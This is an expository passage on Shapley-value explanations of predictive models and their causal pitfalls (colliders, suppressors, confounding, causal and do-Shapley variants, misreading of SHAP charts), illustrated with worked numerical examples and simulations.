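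Cinelli and colleagues describe a real puzzle that may have this structure. Babies of mothers who smoke have a higher risk of death than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers have the lower risk. Smoking, malnutrition and birth defects can all cause a low birth weight. If the mother does not smoke, the low weight is more likely to come from one of the other causes, which may be more dangerous. The lower risk for smokers' babies in this group would then not be evidence that smoking protects them.

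### Common consequences

In the birth-weight puzzle, two causes of the same variable become associated once an analyst holds that variable fixed. A variable with two arrows pointing into it on a path is a *collider*. It blocks the path unless the analyst adjusts for it.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a collider distorts a very simple model. A patient is due for a diabetes test and eats breakfast, against the doctor's instructions. The measured blood glucose is

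G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the others. U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. C and Y are independent.

Martin and Haufe calculated conditional Shapley values for the best possible prediction of diabetes from G and C. High glucose counts in favour of diabetes, and a large breakfast counts against it. The breakfast counts against diabetes because it is an alternative explanation for a high glucose reading, which makes diabetes less likely as the explanation, and not because eating more carbohydrate on the morning of a test prevents the disease.

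The marginal rule does not avoid this. Because the noise is normal, the best prediction is a linear predictor on the log-odds scale:

log odds of diabetes = 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7

Consider two patients who both have a reading of 135. The patient who ate 60 grams of carbohydrate has a 66 per cent probability of diabetes, and the patient who ate 85 grams has a probability of only 3 per cent. On the log-odds scale, the marginal attribution for the larger breakfast is −0.16 × 25 = −4. But if the first patient had eaten 25 grams more, the reading would have been 10 points higher. The log odds would have changed by 0.4 × 10 − 0.16 × 25 = 0, so the prediction would have stayed the same.

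The model breaks the condition that no feature may be a consequence of the outcome. Diagnostic models usually do, because symptoms and test results are consequences of the disease. So even the coefficient of glucose, which looks sensible, is not a causal effect on diabetes. Diluting the blood sample would lower the reading and the predicted probability, but the patient would still have diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a corrected measure that uses a causal graph and gives the breakfast an attribution of zero.

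A collider can also bias a coefficient when every feature in the model is a cause of the outcome. In the stroke study with an unmeasured cause of smoking, the coefficient of age is wrong too, even though nothing confounds age. Suppose the unmeasured cause is stress, and both stress and age make people smoke more. Among people who smoke the same amount, the younger ones then tend to be more stressed. The model holds smoking fixed, so the coefficient of age includes part of the effect of stress, with the opposite sign. Dropping smoking from the model would remove this bias, but Westreich and Greenland point out that estimating the effect of HIV requires including it.

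Sometimes the collider determined who entered the data and is not itself a feature. Cinelli and colleagues cite a puzzle about nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, where the recorded height of adult men fell while childhood nutrition improved. The records come from soldiers and prisoners. If tall men had better opportunities elsewhere, and those opportunities improved over time, fewer of them would have enlisted, and recorded height would have fallen even if the population's height had not. Changing the model's features cannot reveal this kind of selection.

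### Suppressors

The breakfast improves the prediction by accounting for a disturbance in the glucose reading. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. Definitions vary, and Martin and Haufe treat suppression and collider bias as two sides of the same coin. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, reduce the idea to two features:

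x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal the model should recover and d is an independent disturbance. For example, x₁ might be a recording from a brain region where seizures occur, and x₂ a recording from an unaffected region that picks up the same noise. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important, although x₂ contains no information about s.

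If s = 1 and d = 3, the marginal attributions are 4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. If s and d are standard normal, the conditional attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which are smaller in magnitude but have the same problem. The suppressor, x₂, still gets a nonzero value because it changes the prediction when added after x₁, although it adds nothing when added first.

The disturbances do not have to be identical. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) considers one feature that contains signal and noise and a second that contains only noise. Whenever the two noises are correlated, the best linear classifier must give the second feature a nonzero weight. The ratio of its weight to that of the first feature is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. Even a weak correlation can therefore produce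 a large weight if the second feature's noise is much smaller than the first's.

Gjølbye and colleagues call the attribution for a suppressor a false positive, which it is for somebody looking for the site of a seizure. But the attribution is correct and useful for somebody who wants to know what the program depends on, because the program would fail if the second sensor broke.

Their remedy builds on an earlier method for linear models, which replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. This covariance is zero for the suppressor, as it should be. In the running example with Z, though, it is 4 for the treatment, 3 for health consciousness and 3 for the tea. The remedy removes features that have no association with the output, so it does not remove the tea, which has a strong association but no effect.

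Clark and colleagues tried removing the correlations from the data before training. They used small images in which a model had to distinguish two shapes against a noisy background, and scored 16 attribution methods by how well each located the shapes. Correlated noise in the background made the attributions less accurate. Three of the five decorrelation techniques restored average accuracy almost to its level with uncorrelated noise, but the gains varied widely between attribution methods and models.

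Cheng and colleagues prove that certain features with a misleading nonzero effect on the prediction are independent of the outcome, so a test of independence can expose these suppressors. The test would catch both the breakfast and x₂, but it would miss U₁, the other influences on treatment. U₁ had a coefficient of −2 in the model that contained it but not Z, yet it correlates positively with health and its total effect is +1, since a doctor's advice to take more of the treatment improves health. Cheng and colleagues report that errors the test misses were rare in their experiments, but those experiments used partly simulated data, so a developer can't tell from them how rare such errors are elsewhere.

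### A non-cause that outscores the causes

Researchers also use Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among its features over a whole population. The players are still the features, but v(S) is now a measure of how well the features in S predict the outcome. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, show that a feature with no effect can come first in such a ranking. A, B and C are independent causes, each with mean 0 and variance 4. The target T and another variable S have the same form:

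T = A + B + C + noise

S = A + B + C + noise

The two noises are independent and also have variance 4. S does not affect T, but the same three causes affect both. Ma and Tourani let v be the proportion of T's variance that a linear regression explains.

| Features in the model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| one of the causes | 0.250 |
| S | 0.563 |
| two causes | 0.500 |
| one cause and S | 0.583 |
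| two causes and S | 0.625 |
| all three causes, with or without S | 0.750 |

S adds 0.563 to the explained variance when it comes first, 0.333 after one cause, 0.125 after two and nothing after all three. The four positions are equally likely, so the Shapley value of S is the average, 0.255. Each true cause receives 0.165. Dropping S from the full model would leave the explained variance at 0.75, while dropping A would reduce it to 0.625.

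S scores well for the same reason that the tea has a high conditional value: it summarises the causes, so it predicts well until the causes themselves are known. In the full model, S correctly gets a marginal value of zero because its coefficient is zero. This changes if one cause is missing. Without C, the model's best estimate of C is (S − A − B)/2, so the coefficients of A, B and S all become 0.5. S varies twice as much as A or B, so its mean absolute attribution is twice as large as theirs.

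In the paper's second example, the top-ranked feature, C, is an indirect cause of the target. C influences A and B, and the target is likely when A and B agree and unlikely when they differ. A and B are each almost useless alone for predicting the target, but C alone predicts it correctly 82 per cent of the time. With accuracy as v, the Shapley value of C is about 0.22, and those of A and B are 0.09 each. Someone looking for total effects might be content with this ranking. But the top feature in the other example has no effect on the target, and the scores don't distinguish the two cases. Ma and Tourani conclude that, in general, a feature's Shapley value does not reflect its causal relationship with the target.

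### The same data from different causes

A developer cannot tell from the data alone whether a variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues built four data sets to show students why. Each has an exposure X, an outcome Y and a third variable Z. In all four, X and Z have a correlation of 0.7, and regressing Y on X alone gives a slope of 1. In the last one, Z shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y, a pattern known as *M-bias*.

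| Role of Z | Coefficient of X without Z | Coefficient of X with Z | True total effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| M-bias | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Adding Z is right in only one of the four cases. The size of the change is no guide either, since the coefficient falls by about half when Z is a confounder and by nearly as much when it is a collider. (The figure of 0.55 comes from a sample of 100 points. The equations imply 0.41, which would make the harmful adjustment look even more important than the necessary one.)

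These data sets are similar but not identical, so a large enough sample would reveal some differences. In the running example, even an unlimited sample would not distinguish the possible causal directions. Zoh and colleagues pointed out that reversing the arrow between a confounder and an exposure need not change the correlations, so the treatment or the tea might make people think more about their health. With suitable equations, in which Z equals either half the treatment or half the tea, plus independent noise, all the averages, variances and correlations stay the same. Because the variables are normally distributed, everything else that anyone could measure without intervening also stays the same.

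| What influences what | Total effect of the treatment | Total effect of the tea | Total effect of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z influences the treatment and the tea | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The treatment influences Z, and Z the tea | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The tea influences Z, and Z the treatment | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

The fitted coefficients are 1, 0 and 2 in every row, so our person's marginal attributions are always 2, 0 and 2. The conditional values are also the same, because they depend only on the predictor and the distribution. An attribution of zero for the tea is compatible both with the tea having no effect and with it raising health by 1.5 per unit. With other distributions, the shape of the data can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow, but only with further assumptions about the equations. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) states that, for three variables,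 mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds.

The missing knowledge can be modest. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues recommend asking experts in the subject to draw the causal graph before anyone fits a model or, failing that, checking the order in which things happened. When they repeated their exercise with Z measured before the exposure, adjusting for it gave the correct total effect in the collider, confounder and mediator cases. Under M-bias it still gave 0.88 instead of 1, though several statisticians consider pure M-bias very rare in practice. In the running example, a questionnaire completed before anyone took the treatment or drank the tea would rule out the second and third rows of the table, if health consciousness has not changed since.

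## Shapley values computed from a causal graph

Several methods compute Shapley values using known causal directions between variables. Some explain the model's output, and others explain the outcome the model predicts. They also differ in how they divide credit between a cause and its effects.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues use the value function

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

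This is the average prediction if somebody set the features in S to this person's values in the world. Features that S influences respond, and the rest keep their usual distribution. For the running example's predictor with health consciousness included, x₁ + 2z, the eight values are:

| Features set | Expected treatment | Expected Z | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
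| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X₁, X₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| X₁, Z | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| X₂, Z | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X₁, X₂, Z | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Under the conditional rule, the tea alone had a value of 3, because people who drink that much tea tend to be health-conscious. Making somebody drink tea reveals nothing about them, so here its value is 0. The tea never changes v, so its Shapley value is 0. The treatment adds 2 if it comes before Z and 1 if it comes after, for an average of 1.5. Z adds 3 if it comes before the treatment and 2 if it comes after, for an average of 2.5.

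The method also splits each gain into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the average prediction when the feature takes its value and the other unknown features keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change when those other features respond. Z's direct part is 2 in every order. Its indirect part is 1 if Z is set before the treatment, because one more unit of health consciousness raises expected treatment by one, and 0 otherwise. Z's 2.5 therefore consists of 2 direct and 0.5 indirect points. The treatment's 1.5 is all direct.

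Even with the right graph, these numbers are not causal effects per unit. The treatment's 1.5 points for 2 units above average come to 0.75 per unit, while its true effect is 1. Z's 2.5 lies halfway between its direct effect of 2 and its total effect of 3. The numbers differ from the effects because attributions must sum to the prediction. Multiplying each total effect by the person's deviation from the mean gives 2 for the treatment and 3 for Z, a total of 5, but the prediction is 4. The extra point comes from the unit of treatment that this person's health consciousness brought about, which is counted under both variables. The causal rule splits that point equally between them, while the marginal rule assigns all of it to the treatment.

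The sign can also mislead. In this model, the treatment's causal Shapley value is x₁ − z/2. Someone with x₁ = 0.4 and z = 1 takes more of an effective treatment than the average person, but their value is −0.1 because they take less than is normal for someone as health-conscious as they are.

### Letting causes enter first

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige, uses causal knowledge to restrict the orders instead of changing the value function. The method keeps the conditional rule but averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the running example, Z enters first, and the treatment and the tea follow in either order. Z gains 3, because z = 1 also raises the expected treatment by 1. The treatment gains the remaining 1. The tea gains nothing, because it carries no further information about health once we know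 Z.

| Rule | Treatment | Tea | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional | 2.11 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Causal | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1 | 0 | 3 |

When the equations are linear, the causal order is complete, no variables are hidden and the model is correct, each feature's asymmetric Shapley value is its total effect times the amount by which it exceeds what its causes predict. Our person's treatment is 2 and their health consciousness predicts 1, so the treatment's value is its effect of 1 times the excess of 1. Dividing that value by the treatment's deviation from the population mean, which is 2, would give an effect of 0.5 instead of the correct 1.

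Asymmetric Shapley values give up the symmetry property, under which two features that add the same amount to every set receive equal shares. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the problem with two independent yes-or-no features and a model that outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When the output is 1, each feature's Shapley value is 1/4. If the user adds an arrow of zero strength from one feature to the other, the marginal, conditional and causal values stay the same, but the asymmetric values become 0 for the supposed cause and 1/2 for the other feature. The supposed cause always enters first, when it reveals nothing about the output, and adding the other feature then determines the output. The problem arises in models in which features interact, but not in a linear predictor with independent features, where each feature's gain is the same in every order.

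The method can use partial causal knowledge. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a user who knows only that one feature is an ancestor of the others can put that feature first and average over all orders of the rest.

### Four graphs with identical data

To compare the rules, Heskes and colleagues take two features, A and B, and a model that ignores A and outputs β times B. Both have mean zero, and when A has the value a, B averages αa. Four causal stories fit the same data:

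- *Chain*: A influences B. For example, season influences temperature in a model of bicycle hire.
- *Fork*: B influences A. For example, a model predicts hotel occupancy from season, and temperature is the feature it ignores.
- *Confounder*: a hidden cause influences both, as a genetic predisposition might influence obesity and sleep apnoea.
- *Cycle*: each influences the other, which is the more usual account of obesity and sleep apnoea.

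With α = 1/2, β = 2, a = 2 and b = 3, the prediction is 6. The table gives A's share, and B receives the rest.

| Graph | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fork | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confounder | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing A in the world would change the prediction only in the chain and the cycle, and A has credit in exactly those two rows only in the causal column. The marginal and conditional values are the same in every row because neither rule uses the graph. The asymmetric method wrongly credits A in the confounder row. Neither feature causes the other there, so the method counts both orders, and the conditional rule gives A credit through its correlation with the other feature. Combining the restricted orders with the causal value function corrects this row and leaves the others unchanged.

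There is no single right way to split credit along the chain. Heskes and colleagues cite psychological theories that support different answers. People may judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which favours an even split, or they may blame the root cause when events follow one another in time. Heskes and colleagues recommend the asymmetric version only when the order in time is clear, and they leave to future user studies the question of whether causal values help practitioners.

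### Do marginal values ignore root causes?

Marginal values contain only direct effects by construction. Heskes and colleagues object that this leaves out root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers. They trained a boosted-tree model on bicycle hire data from Washington, D.C., and compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days had a temperature of about 13 degrees, which is cool for October and warm for December, and the predictions were similar, at 6,117 and 6,241 bicycles. Marginal values were nearly the same for both days, with most of the weight on temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal values gave weight to both season and temperature.

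The same is true in the variant of the running example where health consciousness works only through the treatment. The predictor is x₁ and the prediction is 2. Z gets a marginal value of 0, a causal value of 0.5 and an asymmetric value of 1, while the tea gets 0 under all three rules. The conditional rule gave Z and the tea 0.33 each, so we can use the graph to distinguish them, which we could not do from correlations alone.

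Janzing and colleagues reply that the numbers a program receives do not influence one another. A causal Shapley value can therefore credit a feature that the program never uses. A developer who wants to know whether a program relies on a genetic marker needs a value that is zero when it does not. *Asymmetric Shapley values* also describes explaining the model's own computation as a distinct aim. The objection to marginal values holds when they are used to explain why people hire more bicycles in summer, but not when they are used to audit the program.

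A causal Shapley value can also combine effects that need to be separated. In *PWSHAP*, Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023) consider a college admissions model in which sex may affect the prediction fairly, through some applicants' choice of more competitive departments, and unfairly, through an admissions officer's prejudice. A single value for sex mixes the two. Splitting it into direct and indirect parts separates them here, but would not separate a fair indirect route from an unfair one. Ter-Minassian and colleagues therefore compute the effect of one binary treatment along each causal path. They also criticize causal Shapley values for not showing when one feature changes the strength of another's effect.

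### Partial graphs and hidden confounders

Few people could draw a complete causal graph of their features, so Heskes and colleagues propose a practical version that requires less information. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states for each group whether the leftover correlation within it comes from a hidden confounder or from mutual influence. Setting one feature in a confounded group leaves the other members unchanged, while in a group with mutual influence the other members shift as they would if the user had observed that feature instead of setting it. Users of the software package *shapr* supply the same information.

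The older methods are extreme cases of the causal one. Causal values equal marginal values when all the features form one confounded group, and conditional values when all the features form one group with mutual influence. In causal terms, using the marginal rule means assuming that no feature influences another, and using the conditional rule means assuming that every correlation reflects influence in both directions.

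The first extreme applies to the running example when the developer has no data on Z. The treatment and the tea are correlated only because of Z, a hidden confounder, and the fitted predictor is 5/3 x₁ + 2/3 x₂. If the user describes this situation correctly, the causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones, 3.33 for the treatment and 1.33 for the tea. The calculation is correct, since making our person drink more tea would raise the prediction. But the tea still gets all the credit that its coefficient picked up from Z, because a causal graph of the features cannot repair a coefficient that the confounder has distorted.

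### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

*do-Shapley values*, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoid the distorted coefficient by replacing the model's prediction with the outcome:

ν(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Without Z among the features, setting the treatment to 2 gives an average health of 2, setting the tea gives 0, and setting both gives 2. The do-Shapley values are therefore 2 and 0, which are the true effects times the deviations. With Z included, they are 1.5, 0 and 2.5, the same as the causal Shapley values, because the predictor then equals the expected outcome. Some papers use "do-Shapley values" and "causal Shapley values" interchangeably, but the two differ here when Z is left out.

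The values add up to the expected outcome under these settings minus the population average, so they leave out any difference between the person's expected and actual outcomes. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) prove in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* that this difference can be assigned to the noise as its own share, provided that the noise is added to the rest of the equation and that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and a feature. If our person's health was expected to be 4 but turned out to be 5, the noise would get 1.

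The developer cannot calculate the treatment's value of 2 without data on Z. A causal quantity is *identifiable* if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of one that is not identifiable. A hidden variable U determines X, so that X = U. Under one set of equations, Y = X − U + noise, and under another, Y is only noise. X − U is always zero in the data, so both sets of equations produce identical observations. But setting X to 1 raises Y by 1 under the first set and does nothing under the second. The treatment's effect is not identifiable either, because the treatment has an arrow to health and shares a hidden cause with it. The developer can find the tea's value of 0 without any data, because a correct graph has no route from tea to health.

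Some hidden confounders still leave every do-Shapley value identifiable, as in one of Parafita and colleagues' test graphs, where a hidden variable influences two of the features.

### One model for all the interventions

Identifiable values can still be laborious to compute. The original approach derives a separate formula for each set of features and trains models for the terms in that formula, and ten features have 1,024 such sets.

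Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model, with an adjustable equation for each variable and a causal graph that the user supplies. Once the model reproduces the distribution of the data, they simulate each intervention by replacing the equations of the features in the set with constants. The trained equations may differ from the real ones, but any model with the right graph and distribution gives the same value for an identifiable quantity.

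They illustrate the result with four yes-or-no variables. Age influences education and seniority, education influences seniority and salary, and seniority influences salary. With a, e and s equal to 1 for an older, educated or senior employee and 0 otherwise, the probabilities are 0.25 for being older, 0.25 + 0.5a for being educated, 0.1 + 0.25a + 0.5e for being senior, and 0.1 + 0.5e + 0.3s for having a high salary. An older, educated, senior employee has a 90 per cent chance of a high salary, against an average of 39 per cent. Working through the sets divides this difference as follows, in percentage points.

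| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| Education | 31.3 | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| Seniority | 19.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |

Age gets no credit under the marginal rule because it is not in the salary equation. Under the conditional rule, learning that an employee has a degree changes the estimate of their age. Parafita and colleagues point out, however, that granting a degree cannot change anyone's age. Seniority gets the least credit under do-Shapley because it is partly a consequence of age and education, which share the credit for that part.

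Parafita and colleagues trained several kinds of causal model on 30 versions of a simulated data set with five features and compared the models' estimates with the true do-Shapley values. Models that fitted the distribution better also gave better estimates, and a model restricted to linear equations did poorly. The pattern was the same when the researchers hid the confounder. Every model had the correct graph, so the tests do not show how a wrong arrow in the graph would affect the estimates.

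The same paper saves time by skipping redundant sets. If health consciousness works only through the treatment, then setting both has the same effect as setting the treatment alone, so one simulation covers both sets. With 100 variables and 1,000 sampled orders, this shortened the calculation from 26 to 21 minutes. Witter and colleagues extend this by listing all groups of equivalent sets directly from the graph. Their algorithm evaluates each group once and gives exact values. The number of groups ranges from roughly the number of features, for a simple chain, to the number of all possible sets. Across 156 real data sets, it was often far below that maximum. Witter and colleagues learned the graphs from the data and treated them as the truth, so this result concerns only speed.

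Witter and colleagues also prove that if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable, then so is the effect of setting any combination. Confirming that the values exist therefore takes far fewer checks. Previously, a user might have had to test every set of features for identifiability, and one failure late in the process would invalidate the whole calculation. With 20 features, 20 checks replace up to a million. The developer without data on Z would see the treatment fail its check before spending any time on training.

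### Observing the feature and setting its context

In most diagnostic models the features are consequences of the outcome, so do-Shapley values give every symptom zero. Martin and Haufe wanted a measure that credits informative symptoms without crediting something like the breakfast in their diabetes example. Their *cc-Shapley value*, short for causal context, observes the feature under study and sets all the others by intervention. The gain of feature j in the context S is

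E[ Y | xⱼ, do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

and the usual Shapley weights average these gains over all contexts.

The intervention matters because observing a collider associates its causes with each other, whereas setting its value removes the arrows into it and so creates no association. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no open path to the outcome always receives a Shapley value of zero. The breakfast meets this condition, but the tea does not, because health consciousness leaves an open path between the tea and health.

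In the running example, the tea gains 3 with no context, since people who drink that much tea have an average health of 3. With the treatment set to 2, the tea gains 2, because it still suggests a health consciousness of 1. It gains nothing when the context includes Z. The weights are 1/3 for the empty context and 1/6 for the treatment alone, so the tea's value is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, even more than its 1.11 under the conditional rule. The treatment gains 4 in contexts without Z and 1 in contexts with it, for an average of 5/2. Z gains 3 without the treatment in the context and 2 with it, which also averages 5/2.

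These values sum to 19/3, or 6.33, although the prediction is only 4 above the average. Martin and Haufe accept this consequence of their definition. Any association between a feature and the outcome counts when that feature is under study, but only its causal influence counts when it serves as context for another feature, so the gains along an order need not add up to 4. The method removes collider bias but not confounding between the feature under study and the outcome. The tea's 4/3 measures tea's association with health, not a share of the prediction or a causal effect.

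Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and compared a feature's coefficient alone with its coefficient in the context of a second feature. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's coefficient greatly, while setting it by intervention changed the coefficient very little. In a simulated diabetes study, body-mass index had a negative conventional Shapley value but a positive cc-Shapley value. The conventional value was negative because blood glucose and long-term blood sugar are consequences of both weight and diabetes. In real measurements of proteins in cells, the cc-Shapley values of two proteins were closer than the conventional values to the proteins' simple association with the target. This is reassuring only if the simple association was free of confounding, which cannot be determined from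 this comparison.

### When the graph is wrong

All these methods assume the user's causal graph is correct. The previous section gave three graphs that fit the running example's data equally well, and the causal and asymmetric values depend heavily on which one the user chooses.

| What influences what | Causal values (treatment, tea, Z) | Asymmetric values (treatment, tea, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Z influences the treatment and the tea | 1.5, 0, 2.5 | 1, 0, 3 |
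| The treatment influences Z, and Z the tea | 3, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 0 |
| The tea influences Z, and Z the treatment | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 1, 3, 0 |

The do-Shapley values equal the causal ones in every row. Drawing the wrong arrows can raise the useless tea's credit from zero to a third of the total, or to three quarters with the asymmetric method. The larger swings in the last column support the view of Heskes and colleagues that symmetric values are less sensitive to such mistakes, but 2.5 and 1 are still very different values for Z. The marginal values are the same in every row because they don't depend on the arrows.

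An incomplete graph can be just as harmful, and identifiability checks do not detect it because they test only whether the graph determines the answer, not whether the graph is correct. Suppose the developer without data on Z draws arrows from the treatment and the tea to health, and adds a hidden common cause of the treatment and the tea, but forgets that this cause also influences health. Every do-Shapley value is identifiable in that graph. The calculation returns 3.33 for the treatment and 1.33 for the tea, while the correct values are 2 and 0. The returned values equal the marginal values of the confounded model, but they are now presented as effects on health.

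Omitting an arrow is usually worse than adding a false one. If the developer has measured Z and draws a needless arrow from tea to health, the arrow's fitted strength will be close to zero, so it will do little harm. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which presents a related attribution method, tested this by altering the graph in simulations, including one of a gene network. Removing or reversing arrows made the attributions worse, while adding false ones made little difference. Asymmetric values are an exception because even an arrow of zero strength can change which orders they use.

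Some methods estimate the graph from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this and weights each feature by its estimated total effect, so a feature with no causal path to the outcome gets zero. In their linear simulations, Martin and Haufe recovered the graphs with an algorithm that relies on non-normal noise. That algorithm would fail on the running example, where all the noise is normal.

Expert judgement also has limits. Parafita and colleagues used common sense to draw the graph for an application to diabetes data, and they warn that its medical conclusions are not necessarily rigorous and that their estimates are sensitive to errors in the graph. Where experts disagree about an arrow, an analyst can at least compute the Shapley values under each plausible graph and report the range. In the running example, the ranges would be 1.33 to 3 for the treatment, 0 to 1.33 for the tea and 1 to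 2.5 for health consciousness.

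## How attributions are misread in practice

Most people who consult a Shapley explanation have no causal graph. They see a chart with a bar for each feature, and many read the bars as causal effects. Sarpong and Commey collect false statements from published applied papers. One is that a feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, which is false even as a claim about the model. When the model in the running example includes health consciousness, our person's treatment has an attribution of 2, but one more unit of treatment raises the prediction by only 1.

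### What readers infer from the bars

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. One of the explanations showed SHAP values for an applicant with a score of 31. Participants could generally see which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. They also had to say, from the bars alone, what would happen to the score if a feature increased, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. Neither can be determined from the bars, but four participants inferred the direction of change from the bars' sign and size, and three inferred what the applicant should do. One reasoned that the features with negative bars must have low values, so "we need to increase them".

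The sign of a feature's attribution doesn't show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the prediction. In a linear predictor, the attribution bⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) is negative if the coefficient is positive and the value is below average, or if the coefficient is negative and the value is above average. An applicant could get an attribution of −5 for paying bills on time less often than average or for having more debts than average. Raising the feature would improve the score in the first case and lower it in the second.

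These participants were wrong about the model itself, apart from any question about the world. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common the mistake is, and asking people for an answer may have encouraged them to guess. But the mistake was hard to correct. When Xuan and colleagues showed the participants two other kinds of explanation beside the bars, some treated the new charts as confirmation of what they already believed. People also often kept their old belief when a chatbot supplied the right explanation for each question. In an online study with 316 participants, a chatbot did help when it first told people which questions they couldn't answer with the explanation on their screen, and why, and then offered an explanation they could use. A warning next to the chart is therefore likely to help more than a second chart.

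Other readers take the bars in an attribution chart to show what causes outcomes in the world. *EUCA* (2021), a user study of several forms of explanation, reports that all the participants found feature attribution intuitive, but some assumed it was causal. One participant, who was thinking about improving her health, said that "you could target the biggest factors". *CoAX* (2026) describes a different error among 20 undergraduates who used importance scores to sort cases into two categories. Some of them learned patterns in the scores alone and ignored the feature values. Technical training does not reliably prevent misuse either, since Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists.

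### Customer retention: a simulation with known effects

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the shap package's documentation, shows what could happen if a company targeted the biggest factors. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers who either renew a subscription or let it lapse. They wrote the simulation's equations, so they know the true effect of every variable.

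The strongest influence on renewal is *product need*, how much customers feel they need the product. It also influences how much they use the product, what discount they receive and how many bugs they report. The company cannot observe product need or the number of bugs a customer runs into, only the number the customer reports. Dillon and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on the eight features the company does have and computed the SHAP values. By these values, discount, advertising spend and bugs reported were the three most important features. Two of these have no effect on renewal, and the third has the opposite effect to the one its attributions suggest.

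| Feature | Pattern in the attributions | True effect on renewal | Decision that a causal reading would prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, higher prediction | None | Add bugs to the product |
| Discount | Larger discount, lower prediction | Slightly positive | Stop offering discounts |
| Advertising spend | More spending, higher prediction | None | Spend more on advertising |
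| Sales calls | Positive but too weak | Positive | Make too few calls |
| Regional economy | Better economy, higher prediction | Positive, and similar in size | Expect more renewals in a boom, which is correct |

*Bugs reported.* Customers who need the product more use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they report a larger share of them. A bug report is therefore a sign that the customer needs the product. In the simulation's code, one more unit of product need directly raises the log odds of renewal by 1.26, while each bug a customer runs into lowers them by 0.0175. It would take 72 bugs to cancel one unit of need, so the attributions don't show the harm that bugs do.

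The sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. Product need accounts for up to 25 percentage points of the discount, and chance for up to another 25. Even the largest possible discount, 50 per cent, raises the probability of renewal by no more than about 4 percentage points. Confounding by product need easily outweighs this small true effect and makes discounts appear to reduce renewal, as confounding reversed the sign for the slightly harmful treatment in the running example.

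*Advertising spend.* The company advertises most to active users and to customers whose product was just upgraded. Heavy use and a recent upgrade both make renewal more likely, and both are features in the model, so a model that recovered the true equation would ignore advertising. But the training method favours simple models, and advertising spend combines information about several causes in one number, so the model relies on it. Dillon and colleagues point out that this result, unlike the one for bugs, looks sensible. A company could easily spend the money before discovering the mistake.

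Each sales call also counts as an interaction with the customer, and there are few other interactions, so the two columns are nearly the same. The model gives most of the credit to interactions. In the code, one call raises the log odds of renewal by about 0.27: 0.035 directly, 0.105 through the interaction, and about 0.13 through product need, because calls make customers feel that they need the product more. Dillon and colleagues trained another model with sales calls as its only feature, and its attributions were closer to the true effect because the simulation assigns calls at random. They also suggest that removing interactions from the full model would be enough, but this is doubtful because usage, discount and bug reports all depend on product need and would still take some of the credit for the effect that passes through it.

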